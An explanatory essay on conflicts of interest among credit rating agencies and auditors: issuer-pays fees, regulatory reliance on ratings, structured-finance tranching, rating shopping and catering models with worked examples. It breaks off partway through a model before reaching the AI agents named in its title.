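# Competition for paying clients and honesty toward outsiders: credit rating agencies, auditors and AI agents

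## Who pays rating agencies and auditors, and who relies on them

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Both are intermediaries, firms that one party hires to judge something others will rely on. A rating agency's paying client is usually the seller of the bond, who also chooses the agency. An audit firm's paying client is the company it audits. Most users of these judgments are outsiders, who neither choose nor pay the intermediary. They include bond investors, banks, suppliers, regulators and people thinking of buying shares. The client benefits from the judgment mainly because outsiders believe it.

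### What a credit rating is

A bond is a tradable loan in which a company or government, the issuer, borrows from investors and promises to repay them with interest. The three largest rating agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) sets out a scale from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to pay, down to D, for default. Grades from AA to CCC can carry a plus or minus sign, and each step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and those rated BB+ or lower are "speculative grade", or junk.

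S&P presents its ratings as opinions about relative risk. It regards an AA bond as less likely to default than a BBB bond, but attaches no exact probability to either. Past defaults do allow rough estimates, and Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, reproduce those that Fitch used in one of its own models:

| Rating when issued | Chance of default within ten years |
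|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% |
| AA | 0.89% |
| A | 1.85% |
| BBB | 3.74% |
| BBB- | 7.26% |
| BB+ | 10.18% |
| B | 27.67% |

Default rates differ little between the top ratings. About nine of 1,000 AA bonds would default in ten years, compared with eighteen or nineteen of 1,000 A bonds. If an agency graded a few dozen A bonds as AA, nobody could tell from the defaults alone.

Investors use ratings to screen far more securities than they could study themselves, and banks and businesses use them to assess the firms they deal with. Issuers want ratings because a better one usually means a lower interest rate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) identifies the basic tension between investors, who want accurate ratings, and issuers, who want favourable ones and pay the agencies.

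### Why the issuer pays

Investors used to pay for ratings. John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to subscribers. But a letter grade is easy to pass on, so once one investor had paid for a rating, others could learn it for free. Cheap photocopying made this problem worse in the 1960s.

The agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), a history drawn from the archives of the US securities regulator, cites a newspaper report from October 1970 that Moody's was to charge for corporate ratings. Issuers had reason to accept the fee, because a good rating gave them an advantage with nervous investors. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway that year had ended a long period with few large corporate defaults.

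Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, agencies don't depend on subscriptions, so they can publish their ratings free to everyone, including small investors. Issuers may also give them information that the public does not have. The arrangement brought in money for analysis. The economic historian Richard Sylla, whose work Smith and Wright review, found that the leading agencies had only a handful of analysts before the change; by 1995 S&P employed 800 and Moody's 560. The drawback is a conflict of interest, since an agency may rate too generously to keep a client. There is some evidence that ratings rose when issuers began to pay.

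Rating agencies still face a conflict of interest when investors pay them. A subscriber who already owns a bond gains from an upgrade, while one who plans to buy newly issued bonds may prefer a low rating, because the issuer would then have to offer a higher yield. When issuers pay, nearly all the pressure is towards higher ratings.

### How regulation made ratings hard to avoid

Regulators made it difficult for investors to ignore ratings they distrusted. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises US national banks, confined their bond purchases to securities that counted as investment grade in "recognized rating manuals". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, also tied a rule for brokers to ratings. Its net capital rule requires a broker to hold enough assets to cover its debts, and it counts risky assets at less than their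 full value, a deduction called a haircut. Under the 1975 version, a bond could qualify for a smaller haircut if "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, judged it investment grade. In March 1976 SEC staff confirmed that the phrase meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

Smith and Wright show how casually this came about. The draft rule of December 1972 did not mention rating agencies. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which had a similar rule for its own members, proposed using ratings during the public consultation. SEC officials adopted the rule even though they privately doubted that the ratings were reliable and argued over whether to endorse agencies that depended on issuers' fees.

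Rules for insurers and pension funds then began to use NRSRO status too, but few agencies obtained it. According to a history from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, only four more agencies gained the status in the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC published no criteria for the status until Congress required it to in 2006.

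Scholars disagree about how much this mattered. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that the rules gave the agencies a "regulatory license." In his view, investors needed the ratings for legal reasons, so an agency could prosper even as its ratings lost their value as information. Sylla regards the designation as a minor detail. If Partnoy is right, reputation is a weaker check on agencies than it seems, because an agency with a poor record keeps its customers as long as the rules accept its ratings.

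In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, but private contracts and state insurance regulation still rely on ratings. According to the SEC's annual staff report (2025), insurers commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against an investment. Many fund managers' guidelines also require ratings from particular agencies, often naming the big three, and some bond indices do the same.

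Ten agencies held NRSRO status at the end of 2024. At the end of 2023, they had 2,113,208 ratings outstanding, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch accounted for 94.15 percent of them. That figure overstates the three agencies' dominance, because about three quarters of all ratings are of government bonds, where smaller agencies barely compete. The three had 67 percent of the ratings of securities backed by pools of loans. The SEC examines every NRSRO each year, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

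### One pool, three tranches

Rating agencies play a much larger part in structured securities than in ordinary corporate bonds. To create a structured security, an arranger, usually an investment bank, pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. Losses fall first on the junior tranche and reach the senior tranche only after the tranches below it have lost everything.

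Coval and colleagues illustrate this with three bonds. Each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The arranger pools the bonds and sells three $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if any bond defaults, the middle one if at least two default, and the senior one only if all three do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), the middle one 2.8 percent and the junior one 27.1 percent. The senior and middle tranches are therefore safer than any of the three bonds.

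This result depends on the bonds defaulting independently. If they always default together, each tranche has the same 10 percent risk as the bonds. For an intermediate case, suppose that one time in five the three bonds must all have the same outcome, and that otherwise they default independently. This gives a default correlation of 0.2.

| Tranche | Independent defaults | Correlation of 0.2 | Defaults always together |
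|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Middle | 2.8% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Junior | 27.1% | 23.7% | 10% |

Each column adds up to 30 percent because the correlation moves risk between the tranches without changing the expected loss on the pool. If an agency gave AAA to every tranche with a default risk below 3 percent, the share of the same pool rated AAA would depend on the correlation the agency assumed. It would be two thirds if the agency assumed independence, one third if it assumed a correlation of 0.2, and zero if it assumed that the bonds default together.

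The effect is stronger in real pools, which are larger. Coval and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 bonds, each rated just below investment grade with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. They assumed that investors would recover half the value of a defaulted bond and that the correlation was 0.20. The senior tranche, which bore only losses above 12 percent of the pool, made up 88 percent of the pool and was rated AAA. When they pooled the middle tranches of 40 such deals and divided that pool into new tranches, part of it was also rated AAA. Around 2007, roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

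A manufacturer that wants a better rating has to become a safer borrower, which takes years, whereas an arranger can read the agency's published criteria and set the tranche boundaries to fit them. Investors accept a lower yield on AAA debt, so the arranger makes more money on every deal if the agency's assumption about correlation is slightly more generous. The business mattered to the agencies too. In 2006, Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating structured products, more than it earned from rating corporate bonds.

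### What an audit opinion is, and who picks the auditor

An audit opinion has far fewer grades than a credit rating. If the accounts are fair in all material respects, the auditor issues an unqualified, or clean, opinion. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a particular item, which the auditor either disputes or could not check. If errors affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to judge the accounts disclaims an opinion.

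Two other warnings appear often in research on auditing. A going-concern warning means the auditor has serious doubts about whether the company can stay in business, in the United States usually over the coming year. The company's accounts may still be accurate, so the same report can contain both this warning and a clean opinion. The other warning concerns internal control, the checks inside a company that should catch error and fraud in its accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of larger listed companies in the United States give a separate opinion on these controls, and a single material weakness makes that opinion adverse. Most companies receive clean reports, so leniency in auditing usually means leaving out a warning.

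Shareholders need audits because they own the company but do not run it, and managers know far more about its performance than they do. Lenders, suppliers, tax authorities and prospective investors also read the audited accounts. The company pays the auditor, so its current shareholders share the cost, while the other readers pay nothing.

Shareholders formally appoint the auditor by a vote at the annual meeting, but they nearly always approve a firm that someone else has picked. The UK Competition Commission's *Statutory audit services for large companies market investigation* (2013) concluded that shareholders were the primary customers of the audit but that directors had most say in selecting the firm. Large companies have an audit committee of the board to protect shareholders' interests, but the inquiry still found management "highly influential" in the relationship with the auditor.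 In the United States, the law makes the audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor.

Managers also see more of an audit than shareholders do. The Competition Commission described an audit as an "experience" good for management, which learns what it is like by using it, and a "credence" good for shareholders, who must take its quality largely on trust even afterwards. Executives can tell whether the auditors were quick and easy to deal with, but shareholders can't see how hard the auditors pressed management. Although British law limits each engagement to one year, 67 percent of the companies in the FTSE 100 index of large listed firms had kept the same auditor for more than ten years, and 31 percent for more than twenty.

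### What intermediaries owe to outsiders in law

Courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue over careless work. In the classic American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about a million dollars, but the company was insolvent, and the lender Ultramares lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, of New York's highest court, held that Ultramares could not sue for negligence, because a single slip would then expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud. Many American states have since extended auditors' duty of care to particular people the auditor knows will rely on the work, and federal law lets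 buyers in a public offering sue the auditor of the accounts in the offer document.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an auditor performs a "public watchdog" function and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. The tax authorities wanted an audit firm's working papers on a client, and the firm asked for the kind of confidentiality that protects a lawyer's files. The court refused because a lawyer, unlike an auditor, is the client's advocate. The ruling concerned access to the papers and gave investors no new right to damages.

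In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owe a duty to the shareholders as a body, so that the shareholders can supervise the directors, but not to an investor deciding whether to buy shares, even one who already holds some. Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then taken it over, relying on its accounts. Caparo later alleged that the accounts showed a profit when Fidelity had made a loss.

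Rating agencies have relied on a different defence. They argue that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public concern, and that the US Constitution protects it as free speech, much as it protects a newspaper editorial. American courts have often accepted this argument for ratings published to the general public. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), however, a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. Australian courts went further and held S&P liable to town councils that had bought complex notes with its AAA rating. These cases are exceptions, and an outsider who relies on a careless rating or audit usually has little prospect of compensation. Regulators and the market therefore have to provide much of the discipline on intermediaries.

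### Whether rivalry helps

In most markets, competition encourages quality. A baker who sells bad bread loses customers to a better one, because the people who eat the bread also choose the bakery. Becker and Milbourn describe a broad consensus among policymakers that more competition would improve the quality of credit ratings too, and Congress included competition among the means of protecting investors in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. Researchers were later able to test that belief by studying Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor.

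Competition helps buyers in most markets, but among rating agencies and auditors it could either help or harm the outsiders who rely on their reports. It could help because a reputation for accuracy should make an agency or audit firm worth more to honest clients, since outsiders will believe what it reports. However, clients also choose who rates or audits them. An issuer that dislikes a rating, or a finance director who dislikes an auditor's warning, can take the business elsewhere, and this becomes easier as the number of rivals grows.

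## Shopping: how honest opinions become biased when the client picks

Honest agencies can still leave investors with biased ratings if issuers choose which ratings to publish. Every agency sometimes rates too generously and sometimes too harshly. An issuer that collects several opinions and publishes the most favourable will usually pick one that errs in its favour. Economists call this practice shopping. It causes rating inflation, where published ratings are higher than the credit risk warrants. Companies can shop for audit opinions too, but usually by changing auditors rather than collecting several reports at once.

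### The highest of several honest opinions

Suppose each agency's assessment of a bond equals the bond's true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch, so about two thirds of assessments fall within a notch of the truth. If an issuer consults one agency and publishes the result, the rating is right on average.

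Suppose the issuer consults two agencies and publishes the higher rating. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased here, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. Two such errors differ by 2/√π notches on average, or about 1.13, so the published rating is on average about 0.56 notches too high.

*Exact Lower Moments of Order Statistics in Small Samples* (Jones, 1948) derives exact averages of this kind. With three agencies, the inflation is 3/(2√π), or 0.85 notches. With five, a general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives 1.16 notches. The second opinion adds the most inflation, while the third adds 0.28 notches and the fourth and fifth together add only 0.32.

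In practice agencies read the same accounts and use similar methods, so their errors are probably correlated. Each error then has a part that all the agencies share and a part specific to one agency. The shared part moves every assessment equally, so the issuer gains nothing from it by choosing among agencies. If the errors have a correlation of r, the agency-specific parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − r) notches, and the inflation is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get results for equally correlated errors from those for independent ones.

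| Agencies consulted | Inflation in notches, independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.5 between the agencies' errors removes less than a third of the inflation. The error they share also remains, so all the agencies may still be wrong in the same direction.

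Shopping can matter more near a rating cutoff than these averages suggest. Suppose a bond deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade, and reaches investment grade only if an agency overrates it by at least a full notch. A single agency will overrate it that much 16 percent of the time. If the agencies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 29 percent with two agencies and 58 percent with five.

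The calculation assumes that opinions cost nothing and that the issuer publishes only one. Real issuers pay for ratings, and investors may pay more for a bond with several ratings. Both facts make shopping less attractive than the table implies.

### Complexity and naive reliance

In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp published a theory of shopping that tried to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades had been more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis. If shopping caused the inflation, something must have made shopping more attractive.

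Their answer was that securities had become more complex. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer can see several forecasts before choosing which to publish. Agencies forecast simple assets almost identically, so the issuer has little to gain by shopping, but their forecasts of complex assets differ more. In the calculation above, the inflation is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. With two agencies, it is 0.06 notches when the standard deviation is 0.1 notches, and 1.13 notches when it is 2.

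Structured securities fit this account well. In the three-bond example, raising the assumed correlation from zero to 0.2 halved the share of the pool rated AAA. Two agencies could honestly assume different correlations, since nobody could observe the true one when the deal was sold. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition makes the problem worse because the issuer has more forecasts to choose from.

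Shopping misleads only readers who fail to correct for it. An investor who knows that an issuer consulted three agencies, and that their errors have a standard deviation of one notch, can subtract 0.85 notches from the published rating. If every investor did so, the issuer would have paid for three opinions without raising the average price of its bonds. Skreta and Veldkamp's result therefore requires investors to take a published rating at face value, without allowing for the issuer's motives in selecting it.

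Some investors take ratings at face value because their investment rules are based on them. A fund whose guidelines allow it to buy BBB- bonds may buy an inflated BBB- bond as readily as a sound one. Becker and Milbourn add that the least sophisticated investors probably need ratings most and are the least able to notice when a grade's meaning changes. Other buyers seem to make some allowance for inflated ratings. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that corporate bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default, but that investors demanded higher yields on them.

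To correct a rating properly, an investor has to know how many opinions the issuer sought, because that number determines how much to subtract. If the investor knows that a rating is the higher of two, they can subtract 0.56 notches and get a better guide than a single opinion. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.83 notches, compared with 1 for a single opinion and 0.71 for the average of both.

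### When investors cannot see whom the issuer asked

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) showed that hidden contacts between issuers and agencies can produce biased ratings even if investors are fully rational. In the model, an issuer wants to finance a project and at first knows no more about it than investors do. Two honest agencies can each rate the project high or low. The issuer sees the first rating before deciding whether to buy a second, and then chooses what to publish.

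If investors know which ratings an issuer bought, the issuer gains nothing by hiding one, even if investors can't see the rating itself. The issuer would have published a high rating, so investors assume that a missing one is low. Economists call this unraveling. Rational investors could therefore undo the bias if issuers had to disclose every rating they sought.

With hidden contacts, an investor who sees one high rating cannot tell whether the issuer stopped there or buried a second, low one. Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate this with a case in which 40 percent of projects are good. A good project returns $2 for each dollar invested, a bad one returns nothing, and each rating is correct 90 percent of the time. The risk that a project fails then depends on what the issuer bought as well as on what it published:

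- If the issuer bought one rating and it was high, the risk is 14 percent.
- If it bought two and both were high, the risk is 2 percent.
- If it bought two and they disagreed, they cancel out and the risk is 60 percent, the same as with no ratings at all.

In one version of the example, issuers who receive a high first rating buy a second one 68 percent of the time. As a result, 31 percent of projects with a single published high rating also have a low rating that investors never see. Projects with a single published high rating have an average failure risk of 29 percent, twice what the rating would imply at face value.

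Rational investors expect this and pay about $1.43 for such a project instead of $1.71. They break even on average, but the price is wrong in nearly every case. An issuer hiding a low rating receives $1.43 for a project worth 80 cents, so investors fund a project that nobody who saw both ratings would finance. An issuer that stopped after one good rating is underpaid because it cannot prove that it stopped.

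That discount gives issuers a further reason to shop. A second high rating would raise the price to $1.96, and the issuer can hide a low one. The agencies benefit because they sell more ratings and can charge more for them. When Sangiorgi and Spatt let each agency decide whether to reveal its contacts, the more expensive agency did better by keeping them secret and charging a higher fee. The agencies therefore have little reason to end the secrecy themselves.

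The remedy is harder to apply than the model suggests because, as Sangiorgi and Spatt acknowledge, issuers and agencies have some discretion over what counts as a rating and what is only a preliminary conversation. Disclosure also does little for naive investors, who may see that a rating is missing without inferring that it was probably unfavorable.

In 2009 the SEC proposed a rule that, as its staff explained, would make issuers disclose preliminary ratings when the final rating came from a different agency, so that investors would learn of possible shopping. The SEC never adopted the proposal. Congress left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and according to Sangiorgi and Spatt, the SEC's 2014 rating rules did not require such disclosure either. A 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general took a different approach, requiring the three large agencies to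 charge for preliminary ratings. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's analysis, such upfront fees reduce the incentive to shop but do not remove it.

### Ratings the issuer cannot suppress

Shopping works only if the issuer can keep an unwelcome opinion from investors. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds in the United States had little power to do this. Becker and Milbourn report that Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly there, whether or not the issuer paid. The two agencies covered more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. S&P said in a 2002 statement to the SEC, *Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies in the U.S. Securities Markets*, that it covered more than 99.2 percent of publicly traded US debt and preferred stock.

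An unsolicited rating is one that the issuer did not request. An agency that publishes one takes away the benefit of refusing to pay, but it may have less information. S&P told the SEC that it might assign a lower rating, or none, if an issuer withheld information it had asked for. An issuer might therefore pay partly out of fear. But issuers that expect a good rating have more reason to pay for one, so unsolicited ratings could be lower even if agencies do not punish issuers that refuse. Becker and Milbourn note that the public could not tell which ratings were unsolicited.

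Corporate issuers could not remove their ratings from Moody's and S&P, but they could add a favourable one from Fitch. Sometimes they had a good reason to do so that involved no concealment. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond indices classified a corporate bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that, they used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. The middle of the three is never below the lower of the first two, so adding a Fitch rating could raise a bond's classification but not reduce it. If all three agencies make honest errors of the size assumed above, the lower of two ratings is 0.56 notches too low on average, while the middle of three is right on average. The extra opinion would then raise the rating that counted by removing a bias.

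Researchers disagree about why issuers added the third rating. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, found that it mattered mainly for regulatory purposes, and their tests did not support shopping. According to Becker and Milbourn, one reason for that conclusion was that a higher rating from Fitch did not lower the extra yield investors demanded. But Maehlmann, in *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?*, reported strong evidence from a large sample of US issuers that they sought a third rating when they expected it to be favourable. There is also a hint of shopping in Becker and Milbourn's data, where bonds with a Fitch rating had slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P than otherwise similar bonds.

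Kronlund's evidence suggests that wide coverage limits shopping but does not end it. New corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to rate the issuing firm generously. The pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating, and the effects were larger for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond, which served them almost as well as suppressing it because the rating could no longer affect the price they received.

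Arrangers of structured securities had much more control. An agency can rate a listed company from its public accounts, but it needs the arranger's data to rate a pool of loans, so the arranger can prevent an unsolicited rating by withholding the data. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) report in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that before the Dodd-Frank Act, an arranger that disliked a rating could also pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden. The SEC's 2009 reform package included giving rival agencies the underlying data so that they could publish unsolicited ratings (Retirement Income Journal, *SEC Moves to Bolster Oversight of Rating Agencies*).

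Griffin and colleagues studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a type of structured security, and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Shopping alone does not explain this result, because if agencies keep to their standards, a security with top ratings from two of them should be safer than one with a single top rating, as in Sangiorgi and Spatt's example.

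## Catering: when rivalry makes leniency pay

An agency caters when it loosens its standards to win or keep a client. Shopping works only when agencies disagree, but catering can make all of them too generous at once, so a second AAA rating may offer no extra reassurance. That could explain what Griffin and colleagues found for CDOs.

Catering is risky for the agency because issuers pay for its ratings only while investors believe them. Its honesty depends on how the immediate gain from catering compares with the business it could lose later, and competition affects both.

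### When honesty pays

Suppose a client wants a better rating than its bond deserves and will go elsewhere if the agency refuses. Five quantities matter:

- g is what the agency gains now by being lenient.
- p is the chance that its leniency comes to light.
- d is the discount factor, which converts later income into today's money. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- s is the share of its future business that it loses if it is exposed.
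- V is the value of its future rents, the profits above cost that it expects to earn later if it keeps its good name.

If the agency is honest, its future is worth dV today. If it is lenient, it gains g at once. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out and it keeps V, and with probability p it keeps only (1 − s)V. Leniency is therefore worth

g + d[(1 − p)V + p(1 − s)V] = g + dV − p·d·s·V.

Honesty pays if dV is at least this large, which simplifies to

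g ≤ p·d·s·V.

The right-hand side is the expected cost of exposure. If p, s or V is zero, the agency has no reputational reason to refuse the client.

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 why V matters. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, summarise their argument: firms supply high quality when the future income from a good reputation outweighs the short-run gain from cheating. A firm that only covers its costs has no such income to protect. But high profits should attract new firms until the profits disappear. According to Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, economists reconciled this with lasting profits by supposing that new firms lose money while they build a reputation and recover the loss later. Rating agencies had profits to protect. Camanho and colleagues note that Moody's had the third-highest pre-tax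 profit margin in the S&P 500 share index from 2002 to 2007.

The chance that an agency's leniency will be exposed is harder to judge. Highly rated bonds seldom default even when their ratings are too generous, and if one does, the agency can blame bad luck. Trading may reveal mistakes sooner. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models a market in which investors trade credit risk after the agency publishes its rating. In the model, more informative trading makes the agency's errors more visible and strengthens its incentive to be accurate.

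### One firm, two firms, three firms

The following invented numbers illustrate the condition. In each case the agency gains 12 from leniency, the chance of exposure is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Firms in the market | Future rents of each (V) | Share lost on exposure (s) | Expected cost of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 0.2 | 7.2 | Lenient |
| Two | 100 | 1 | 18 | Honest |
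| Three | 60 | 1 | 10.8 | Lenient |

The monopolist has the most to lose, but it loses only a fifth of its business if exposed, because its users have no other firm to switch to. With one rival in the market, an exposed firm loses all its business, so honesty is more profitable even though each firm's rents are half as large. A third firm reduces each firm's rents again, and the expected cost of exposure falls below 12.

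Bar-Isaac reached a similar result in a formal model of a firm that chooses between high and low quality. Some competition can strengthen the firm's commitment to high quality, because losing its reputation then means losing customers to rivals as well as cutting its price. But with enough rivals, even a good reputation earns so little that the firm makes more money by cheating on quality.

The table holds g fixed, but g may rise when clients can easily move to another agency, because an agency that refuses a client is then more likely to lose the whole account. In the two-firm case, honesty would stop paying once g rose above 18. In Bar-Isaac's model, competition can also weaken the incentive to cut quality, because a firm with a smaller market share produces less and so saves less by cutting it.

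### Why losing a reputation hurts more with rivals

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, explains why s should be higher in a competitive market. Suppose customers can see whether a product turned out well but not whether the firm made an effort, and products sometimes fail despite the effort. A monopolist that always tries hard will eventually convince customers that it is a good firm. They will then attribute a failure to bad luck and keep buying, so the monopolist has little reason to keep trying.

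When a firm has competitors, customers compare it with its rivals. In the equilibrium Hörner focuses on, they leave after a single bad experience, and this threat keeps good firms working hard. The model also has equilibria in which customers are more patient, so competition makes such strict discipline possible but does not guarantee it.

The mechanism is weaker for ratings than for most products. In Hörner's model, disappointed customers leave the firm. An inflated rating disappoints investors, but issuers choose the agency. An agency exposed for inflating ratings therefore loses business only if investors stop paying more for bonds it rates, which gives issuers a reason to switch. Investors whose rules require a rating from a particular agency may be unable to respond like this. Exposure may also discredit all the agencies at once, leaving issuers with no better alternative. In the two-firm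 example, honesty pays only if a firm would lose at least two thirds of its business when exposed.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron failed. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) cite the collapse as an example of severe punishment and note that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies in the financial crisis.

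### Does the stronger discipline outweigh the smaller rents?

Camanho and colleagues built a model of rating agencies in which competition has two opposing effects. Each issuer approaches only one agency, so issuers cannot shop around for a better rating. An agency may be honest by nature or may rate bad projects as good when that is profitable, and investors revise their opinion of it as projects succeed or fail. A better reputation brings the agency more business. Competition disciplines an agency because the agency wants to be the market leader, but it also means sharing future business with a rival.

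Camanho and colleagues solved the model numerically. In their main example, half of all projects are good, and good projects succeed 70 percent of the time. When they averaged over all possible reputations of the rival, competition made an agency more likely to inflate ratings, whatever its own reputation. The exceptions occurred when the rival had a poor reputation and could take little business. Competition disciplined the two agencies most when their reputations were similar, since either could then become the leader.

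This result depends partly on how the model treats market size and fees. Total business is fixed, so a second agency reduces the first one's share, while the fee for a good rating stays the same. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, reaches the same conclusion for the same reason. Competition lowers the value of a good reputation (V in the honesty condition) but not the short-term gain from lying (g). The conclusion could change if competition also reduced fees, or if exposed agencies lost much more business when they had rivals.

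### Booms, complex products and repeat clients

An agency can also become lenient when the number of competitors stays the same. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the agencies' claim that they would never risk their reputations by inflating ratings. In its model, the claim holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products, because that income gives the agency more to lose. In the three-firm example, another line of business worth 10, which exposure would also destroy, raises V to 70 and the expected cost of exposure to 12.6, just enough to make honesty more profitable. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Structured products had become a major source of Moody's income by 2006.

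Camanho and colleagues found that a monopolist was most likely to inflate ratings when its reputation was either very poor or very good. It had little future income to protect when its reputation was poor, and investors attributed failed projects to bad luck when its reputation was very good.

The incentives also change with the economy, as Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*. During a boom, more deals mean more fees from being lenient, which raises g. Few borrowers default, so p falls. If banks are hiring analysts away, careful work costs more. And if the agency expects the boom to end soon, the future business it is protecting is worth less than the business on offer now. Even a small change can make firms lenient. In the two-firm example, reducing the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.13 cuts the expected cost of exposure from 18 to 11.7, which is enough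 for both firms to become lenient.

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, adds that an agency may want a reputation for leniency among issuers, who may prefer a lenient agency, as well as the credibility it needs with investors. It can have both because its reputation for leniency is private. In a market with few issuers, an agency can inflate a rating partly to show a client how it will treat the next deal.

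Frenkel argues that this explains why rating inflation occurred in structured securities, where a few arrangers brought most of the business. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers. Such repeat business increases g. In the two-firm example, if a lenient rating earns 12 now and makes the client's later deals worth more than 6 in today's money, the gain exceeds the expected cost of exposure.

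### Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model

Bolton and colleagues (2012) combined catering with shopping in a model with an issuer, one or two rating agencies and many investors. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest are bad and default with a known probability. An agency's analysis is informative but sometimes wrong, and only the agency knows what it found.

The events happen in this order:

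1. Each agency announces its fee.
2. It analyses the investment and shows the issuer a good or a bad report, which need not match its findings.
3. The issuer decides which reports to buy and publish, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the published reports and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults. If it defaults, investors discover whether the agency lied, and they ignore a liar's reports from then on.

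The third step creates the conflict of interest. An issuer never buys a bad report, so an agency earns its fee only by writing a good one. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive whom Camanho and colleagues quote, said, "The banks pay only if [the rating agency] delivers the desired rating."

Some investors are sophisticated and understand these incentives, although they cannot see what the agency found. The others are naive and assume that every report is truthful. Without a report, they still consider the investment equally likely to be good or bad. Bolton and colleagues suggest that naive investors could include pension fund managers whose pay depends little on investment performance.

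### When agencies inflate in the model

This example illustrates the condition for ratings inflation, using the payoffs in a 2009 draft by Bolton and colleagues and invented numbers. Each unit of the investment pays $100, or nothing if it defaults. A bad investment defaults 30 percent of the time, each agency's analysis is right 90 percent of the time, and 80 percent of investors are naive.

With no rating, a unit is worth $85 on average. An investor who believes one good report values a unit at $97, and an investor who believes two good reports values it at $99.63. Investors buy two units if they think the investment is probably good, and only one otherwise.

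Suppose there is only one agency and it always writes a good report. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from the report and won't pay $97. The issuer can still sell two units to each naive investor at that price, which brings in an average of $155.20 per investor across the whole market. Without a rating, it would sell one unit to every investor for $85. The inflated report is therefore worth up to $70.20 per investor to the issuer, and the agency can charge that much.

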